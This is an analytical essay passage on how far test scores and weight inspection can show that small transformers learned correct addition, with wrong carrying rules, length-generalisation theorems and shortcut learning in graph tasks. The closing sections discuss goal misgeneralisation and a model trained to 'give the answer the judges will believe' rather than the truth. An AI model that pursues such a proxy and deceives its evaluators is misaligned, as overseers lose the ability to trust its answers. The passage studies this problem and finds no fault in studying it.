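Inspecting the network can, in principle, reveal errors that tests miss, because the weights determine the answer to every possible sum and a test covers only a sample. With a complete and correct description of the network's calculation, we could work out which sums it gets wrong without trying them.

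The available descriptions of these networks are incomplete, and researchers measure how complete they are on samples of problems. A description of a five-digit adder could leave out everything that handles carries through two or more columns whose digits sum to nine and still reproduce 98.65% of the right answers on random sums. That is more than the 94% that Quirke and colleagues kept in their five-digit network. The behaviour that a description doesn't explain could therefore be the same rare cases that a random test misses, unless the researchers choose problems that contain them. Nikankin and colleagues, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, used only correctly answered problems for their patching, which makes it harder to find what causes the errors.

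A researcher who finds attention heads that match digits by their labels has a reason to expect the same behaviour at other lengths, which a perfect score at the trained lengths does not provide. But these heads can become less precise as the number of tokens grows. Zhou and colleagues at DeepMind suspected that attention occasionally failed in networks that were perfect at 40 digits but made scattered errors at 100. Inspecting these networks at 40 digits might not have revealed the problem.

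The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues are the strongest evidence so far that inspection is useful, because the researchers could tell the two methods apart by removing a layer and testing only on lists of the trained length. They still had to test longer lists to learn which method worked on those.

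## What a passed or failed test supports

Tests on longer numbers don't prove that a model that fails never learned addition, that a model that passes did learn it, or that a model that passes after a change of encoding had already learned it before the change.

### Failing on longer numbers

The argument from failure has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that has learned addition gives the right answer for numbers of every length.
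2. This model gives wrong answers once the numbers are longer than those in its training.
3. Therefore it has not learned addition.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is doubtful. A person who can add would probably get a 10,000-digit sum wrong, and nobody would conclude that they can't add. A model might similarly fail for reasons that have little to do with the rule it learned.

A network that fails on longer sums may never have trained on the positions where the extra digits stand. In small networks this is only part of the explanation, since the networks of Cho and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues at Apple failed on longer plain sums even after random shifts had trained every position vector. Adding two unlabelled numbers also requires finding which digits belong together, so a network that cannot do this for eleven digits lacks a part of column addition, however well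 it adds the digits within each column.

The errors could also be slips in carrying out a correct algorithm, but slips cannot explain a sudden collapse in accuracy. If a network answers 1,000 random five-digit sums correctly, its error rate is probably below 0.3%, or about 0.06% per column. With independent slips at that rate, it would get at least 99.6% of six-digit sums right. The six-layer network that Jelassi and colleagues trained with absolute positions got 1.8% right. Slips remain a plausible explanation when accuracy declines gradually, as it does in large language models.

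Huang and colleagues prove that no single transformer of the kind they study can do plain addition at every length. To handle longer numbers, the network must grow in some way, such as in its depth, the size of its weights or its numerical precision. Failure at a great enough length is therefore not evidence about what training achieved.

Even when the digits are lined up, the difficulty depends on the order of the columns. A column is labelled b if it starts a carry, a if it stops any carry, and e if it passes a carry along. If the columns come units first, the sum gains an extra digit exactly when the last letter other than e is b. Huang and colleagues prove that no program in C-RASP, the language they use to predict length generalisation, recognises the strings that meet this condition, and their networks failed on long ones. If the leading columns come first, a short counting program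 can check the equivalent condition, which is that the first letter other than e is b. A network that writes its answer units first avoids the harder version, because it can work out each carry from the digit it has just written.

Before blaming training, an experimenter needs evidence that a network of the same size can do the task at that length and in that format. One successful run is enough. The best of the ten DeepMind runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, so the architecture does not explain why two others scored close to zero.

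*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* argues that failures on longer inputs reflect limits specific to length, such as positional encodings, rather than an inability to compute new rules. In its main experiment, two-layer transformers predict how a row of 101 binary cells changes over time. In the strictest version, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contained an odd number of ones. Training never scores the prediction for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns, but a wrong guess for that pattern causes errors in later predictions that training does score. Methods that copy the answer from similar patterns must fail, because changing any one cell reverses the answer. In one set of longer training runs, 47 of 60 networks recovered the missing answer.

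This is good evidence that a transformer can learn part of a rule without direct examples of it. But the row always had 101 cells, so the experiment did not test length generalisation. Evidence about what the architecture can learn also does not settle what a particular failed adder has learned.

A narrower version of the argument holds despite the objections. A network has not learned the whole procedure for a given length if it fails at that length far more often than slips would explain, even though a network of its size can handle that length and format. It may still have learned parts of the procedure. Lee and colleagues' network, for example, miscopied longer numbers but added the columns correctly.

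### Passing on longer numbers

The argument from success takes an extra step:

1. A rule tied to the trained lengths gives wrong answers on longer numbers.
2. This model gives right answers on numbers much longer than those in its training.
3. Therefore its rule is not tied to the trained lengths.
4. Therefore its rule is addition.

The first three lines are sound, at least for the lengths in the test. The fourth does not follow, because a rule can work at every tested length and still be wrong about something else. If the test has 1,000 random sums at each length, a rule that fails on less than about 0.3% of random sums at a given length has at least a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 right.

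The five-column carrying rule is well inside this class, since it gets about 0.04% of 100-digit sums wrong. A rule that adds correctly up to 500 digits but fails beyond that is also well inside it if the test stops at 100 digits.

Another wrong algorithm aligns the digits from the left. It treats 478 + 56 as 478 + 560 and gives 1038 instead of 534. This rule is always right when both operands have the same number of digits. The main DeepMind tests used operands of equal length, so they could not have exposed it, although nothing suggests that those networks followed it. In a test that drew both numbers uniformly from all numbers with up to 100 digits, about 82% of the pairs would have equal lengths, and the rule would fail on nearly all the rest.

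Some real networks also belong to this class. The Neural GPUs of Price and colleagues scored above 99% on long random sums but failed on long carries. Apple's leading-digit-first transformers generalised well to random 50-digit sums but failed on the hard-carry test.

Success on longer numbers excludes some rules that an in-distribution test cannot, such as separate tables for the trained places and the rule that adds only the last few digits. It hardly changes the odds between column addition and the five-column rule, because a perfect score on 1,000 random 100-digit sums is only about 1.5 times as likely under column addition. If the two rules were considered equally likely before the test, column addition would be about 60% likely after it. A few correct answers to problems like 999999 + 000001 would practically exclude the five-column rule.

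### Passing after a change of encoding

Some failures disappear when the experimenter gives the network place-value labels, which suggests this argument:

1. A network with an ordinary positional encoding fails on longer numbers, and one with a place-value encoding succeeds.
2. The encoding affects how a network finds the digits, not how it adds them.
3. Therefore the failed network already had the right rule for adding.

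However, the two networks have different weights. Cho and colleagues trained a new network instead of relabelling the input of a failed one, and so did the Abacus researchers. An encoding can also change which rule a network learns for adding. The learning curves of Jelassi and colleagues are consistent with a network learning one rule for all columns under relative positions and a separate rule for each column under absolute positions. If this interpretation is right, the second premise is false.

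The comparison supports the claim that alignment was a large part of what made the task hard to learn. But the successful network's score is not evidence about whether the failed network could already carry correctly.

To find out whether a network that fails on longer sums has learned the wrong rule for adding or only fails to align the digits, an experimenter has to leave its weights unchanged. One way would be to overwrite its attention patterns on a longer sum so that it attends to the right digits. If it then computed the columns and carries correctly, it had learned the right rule and had failed only at alignment.

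Changing a language model's prompt is another way, since it requires no retraining. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, and its accuracy rose, so the same weights could multiply more reliably than they did with the ordinary prompt. But the new prompt also changed the intermediate steps, so better labels may not be the only reason for the improvement.

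A model that fails at alignment has not necessarily learned a sound rule. Training on a second layout partly repaired how Shintani's tiny networks handled position, but they still wrote only the carry where the hundreds digit belonged.

### What each test can expose

The table sets the tests against the wrong rules described so far:

| Test | Wrong rules it can expose | Wrong rules it can miss |
|---|---|---|
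| Random held-out sums at the trained lengths | Memorised answers | Separate tables for each place; carries with a short look-ahead; digits found by their position in the text |
| Longer random sums | Tables that stop at the trained places; adding only the last few digits | Carries with a look-ahead of five or more columns; matching from the left, if the operands are equally long |
| Hard-carry sums | Carries with a short look-ahead | Treating every run of nines as if it received a carry, unless the test also has runs that do not |
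| Changed layout, such as a leading zero | Digits found by their position in the text | Wrong carrying rules |
| Operands of unequal length | Matching from the left; a fixed distance between matching digits | Wrong carrying rules |
| Several random seeds, each with one of the tests above | Wrong rules that only some runs learn | A wrong rule that every run learns |
| Inspection of the weights | Rules with a traceable mechanism, such as a two-column look-ahead | Errors from parts outside the description; attention that fails only on longer inputs |

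Some problems could expose several wrong rules at once. For example, 999999 + 1 has operands of unequal length and a carry through five columns of nine. If a model gets it wrong, the experimenter cannot tell which feature caused the failure. Adding 999998 + 1 to the test helps, because the layout is the same but nothing carries. A model that fails only on the first sum has trouble with the carry. A model that aligns the numbers from the left fails on both, and would give 1099998 for the second.

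### When short inputs settle the long ones

A test covers a finite number of sums, but a theorem can cover all inputs if its assumptions hold. Huang and colleagues proved that, on certain tasks, an idealised learner gets longer inputs right once its training inputs are long enough, but they did not specify how long that is. Izzo and colleagues derived a length that suffices.

Let f be a transformer that performs the intended task and g one that training might produce. Izzo and colleagues prove that there is a length N with the following property. If the outputs of f and g differ by at most ε on every input of up to N tokens, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on every input, however long. For networks with one layer, N is at most of the order of the larger of these two quantities:

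2^(p/γ)  and  L² × Δ⁷ × s⁶ × τ² / ε²

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the number of bits of numerical precision, and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores.
- L measures the size of the weights, and s is the number of different tokens.
- Δ and τ limit the use of position. The position vectors repeat every Δ places, and any other positional effect reaches back at most τ tokens.

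The proof replaces each long input with a short one that has almost the same effect. When the input is long enough, rounding removes all but the largest attention weights, so the output depends mainly on the proportion of each token among those that receive attention. In a simple case, a string of ten symbols with three ones can replace a string of a million symbols with 300,000 ones. If f and g agree on the short string, they must nearly agree on the long one.

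Ordinary values give enormous lengths. With the 13 tokens that Lee and colleagues used, s⁶ alone is about 4.8 million. With 16 bits of precision and a gap of 0.5, the other quantity is 2³², or about 4.3 billion tokens. Izzo and colleagues point out that attention may settle on the largest weights much earlier than in this worst case, so the necessary length could be far smaller.

Testing also cannot confirm the premise, because f and g must agree on every input up to length N, and there are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers alone.

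Another theorem by Izzo and colleagues requires only a small average error on strings of independently drawn tokens, and guarantees only a small average error on longer ones. A model that met such a guarantee could still follow the five-column rule, which is wrong on just 0.45% of random 1,000-digit sums. They also explain why short and long inputs must be somewhat similar. If long inputs contain tokens that never occur in short ones, no training length is sufficient, and a similar problem arises if those tokens are very rare in short inputs. Long carries are similarly rare in short random sums.

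For a class of two-layer networks with unrounded numbers, the bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no procedure can compute a sufficient length for two-layer networks in general. Its proof converts any equation in whole numbers into a two-layer C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution, and no procedure can decide this for all equations. The two results are compatible because Izzo and colleagues limit how sharply a layer's output can change with its input, and C-RASP programs appear to need sharper changes.

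#### More than two layers

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study transformers with any number of layers but no positional encodings, in which every number comes from a fixed finite set F. They prove that if two such networks agree exactly on all strings of up to C tokens, they agree on all strings.

This works because a network of this kind can never return to a state it has left. It can change state only a limited number of times, so if two networks disagree on any string, they must disagree on a fairly short one. For example, a network that detects three or more ones and one that detects four or more agree on every string of up to two symbols but disagree on 111.

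What counts as "fairly short" depends on C, the smaller of two versions of the bound. One version contains the number of values in F raised to the power d + 1, where d is the number of entries per attention head. With 256 values and 16 entries, this power is about 10⁴¹. The other version does not depend on the network's width but grows steeply with the number of layers and tokens.

In practice, training uses a sample of strings and not all of them. For N random strings of up to K tokens, Henry and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error rate on longer strings is at most

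(s / (s − 1)) × B / (N × a(K))

where B measures the complexity of the two networks, and a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K attempts that each succeed with probability 1/s. Take two symbols and C = 10. If K is below 10, a(K) is zero and there is no guarantee. At K = 10 it is 1/1,024, and at K = 20 it is 0.59. Doubling the length of the strings therefore reduces the number needed by a factor of about 600.

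Henry and colleagues tested this pattern on transformers trained in the ordinary way. To match the theory, they kept only runs with perfect training accuracy. One task was to detect whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared. Longer training strings often greatly reduced the number of strings needed, and harder tasks needed more and longer strings. The size of the trained network mattered less than the bound suggests.

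Addition would probably benefit less from longer random examples, because a long carry needs adjacent columns that each sum to nine, whereas letters anywhere in a string count towards covering the alphabet. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers is only about 11 times as likely as adding two 100-digit numbers to produce a carry through ten or more such columns. Balanced carry sampling puts these carries into the training data far more efficiently.

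#### The distance from a trained adder

None of these guarantees covers plain addition at every length. Izzo and colleagues use the same restrictions on position as Huang and colleagues, who proved that plain addition is impossible under them, and Henry and colleagues use even weaker networks. None of the theorems models gradient descent. Izzo and colleagues assume that the trained network is already close to the right one on short inputs, and Henry and colleagues assume that it fits its training data exactly. Henry and colleagues also say that their bounds predict how requirements grow, not realistic numbers for a particular network.

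Even for a task that the theory covers, the guarantee may require more training examples than anyone can supply. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* discusses the task of recognising strings with an even number of ones and at most k ones. A C-RASP program exists for every k, so the theory predicts length generalisation, but trained networks fail even when k is 50. According to the paper's bound, the number of training strings needed may grow exponentially with k. Checking only whether a string has more than k ones requires far fewer training strings, and networks did much better on that task.

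### Training data that rule out a shortcut

Fitting short inputs does not guarantee that a model has learned the right rule, but an experimenter can choose training data on which a wrong rule performs badly. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analyse how this works on a different task. The network receives a graph (a set of points with links between some of them) and must output whether a path connects each pair of points.

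Two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 points were almost perfect on unseen graphs from the same distribution. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, or two separate groups with every point linked to all the others in its group, they got almost none entirely right. These graphs also had 20 points, so length did not cause the failure.

A model could learn either of two rules for this task. The intended algorithm extends paths step by step. The shortcut counts each point's links and predicts that two points are connected if both have many. That prediction is usually right in the random graphs but wrong for two points in separate, densely linked groups.

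For a simplified transformer with non-negative weights, Ye and colleagues prove that L layers can follow paths of up to 3^L links and no longer, because each layer triples the reach. Two layers reach nine links, the length of a ten-point chain, so the networks that failed on these chains had enough layers to follow them.

Training graphs whose shortest paths are longer than nine links favour the shortcut. The step-by-step algorithm cannot connect the ends of such a path in two layers, but the shortcut can still predict that they are connected. Disconnected graphs have the opposite effect, because the shortcut predicts connections that do not exist. The rule the model learns depends on the balance between these two kinds of graph.

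When Ye and colleagues removed graphs beyond the network's reach from training, standard two-layer transformers did well on the two-chain graphs and improved on the densely linked groups. Keeping a small share of overly difficult graphs did no harm, but removing too many graphs hurt performance. One-layer networks did best overall when training included graphs exactly at the limit of their reach but none beyond it.

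So training on problems where the shortcut fails, as in balanced carry sampling, helps only if the network can solve them by the intended method. The one-layer adders of Quirke and colleagues fit this pattern, since more training on long carries did not fix them but a second layer did. However, the graph theory does not cover addition, and the proofs about training assume a simplified architecture and symmetries that real networks only approximate.

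### From arithmetic to other learned properties

In tasks other than arithmetic, too, a good test score may not show which rule a model has learned. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. In one of their examples, classifiers for photographs of the retina that differed only in random seed scored similarly on the standard test but varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The procedure that trained the ten DeepMind adders fits this definition, because all ten were perfect at the trained lengths but differed widely at 100 digits.

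*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies a related failure in systems that can sensibly be described as pursuing a goal. In a new situation, the system keeps its abilities but uses them for a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In one case, a language model was given worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When an expression contained no unknowns, the model often asked a needless question anyway, such as what the value of 6 was. Its arithmetic was fine, but all the examples had been consistent with both asking only for missing values and always asking something before answering.

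As with a proxy algorithm, a test case can show whether the model follows the correct algorithm or a wrong one only if the two give different answers. Such cases are unusually easy to find in arithmetic because a short program can compute the right answer to every sum, and anyone who understands addition knows which properties to vary, such as length, carries and layout.

A concept such as honesty has neither advantage. Suppose people train a model by rewarding answers they judge to be true. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer the judges will believe" earn the same reward except where the judges are mistaken, and the judges cannot label those cases correctly. An experimenter can partly get around this by asking questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judges do not. But success on those questions is evidence of honesty only on questions of that kind, and no equivalent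 of the next digit shows where to look for the next failure. People also disagree about whether a misleading omission is dishonest, so some cases have no agreed answer to test against.

Arithmetic is a favourable case for testing because researchers have a complete answer key, unlimited problems and a good idea of the likely mistakes. Even so, networks with wrong carrying rules pass random tests. Tests of honesty lack all three advantages, so passing one should be even weaker evidence that a model is honest.

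Another objection is that arithmetic is an untypical case. Most of the networks here are small and learned only one exact task. Much of their difficulty comes from aligning digits, which has no obvious counterpart in honesty. Exact-match scoring treats a single wrong digit as total failure, whereas a model can be honest to a degree. A large language model also learns about honesty from hugely varied text, which may rule out many of the simple shortcuts that work on a training set of random sums.

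The objection is convincing about how often models learn a wrong rule and which remedies work. A failure rate for five-digit adders does not estimate how often training produces a dishonest model, and place-value labels do not help with honesty. However, the objection does not refute the logical point that a score on one distribution bounds the error rate only on that distribution. Varied training data may make a wrong rule less likely, but showing this requires cases where the right and wrong rules give different answers, and for honesty those cases are much harder to construct and grade.
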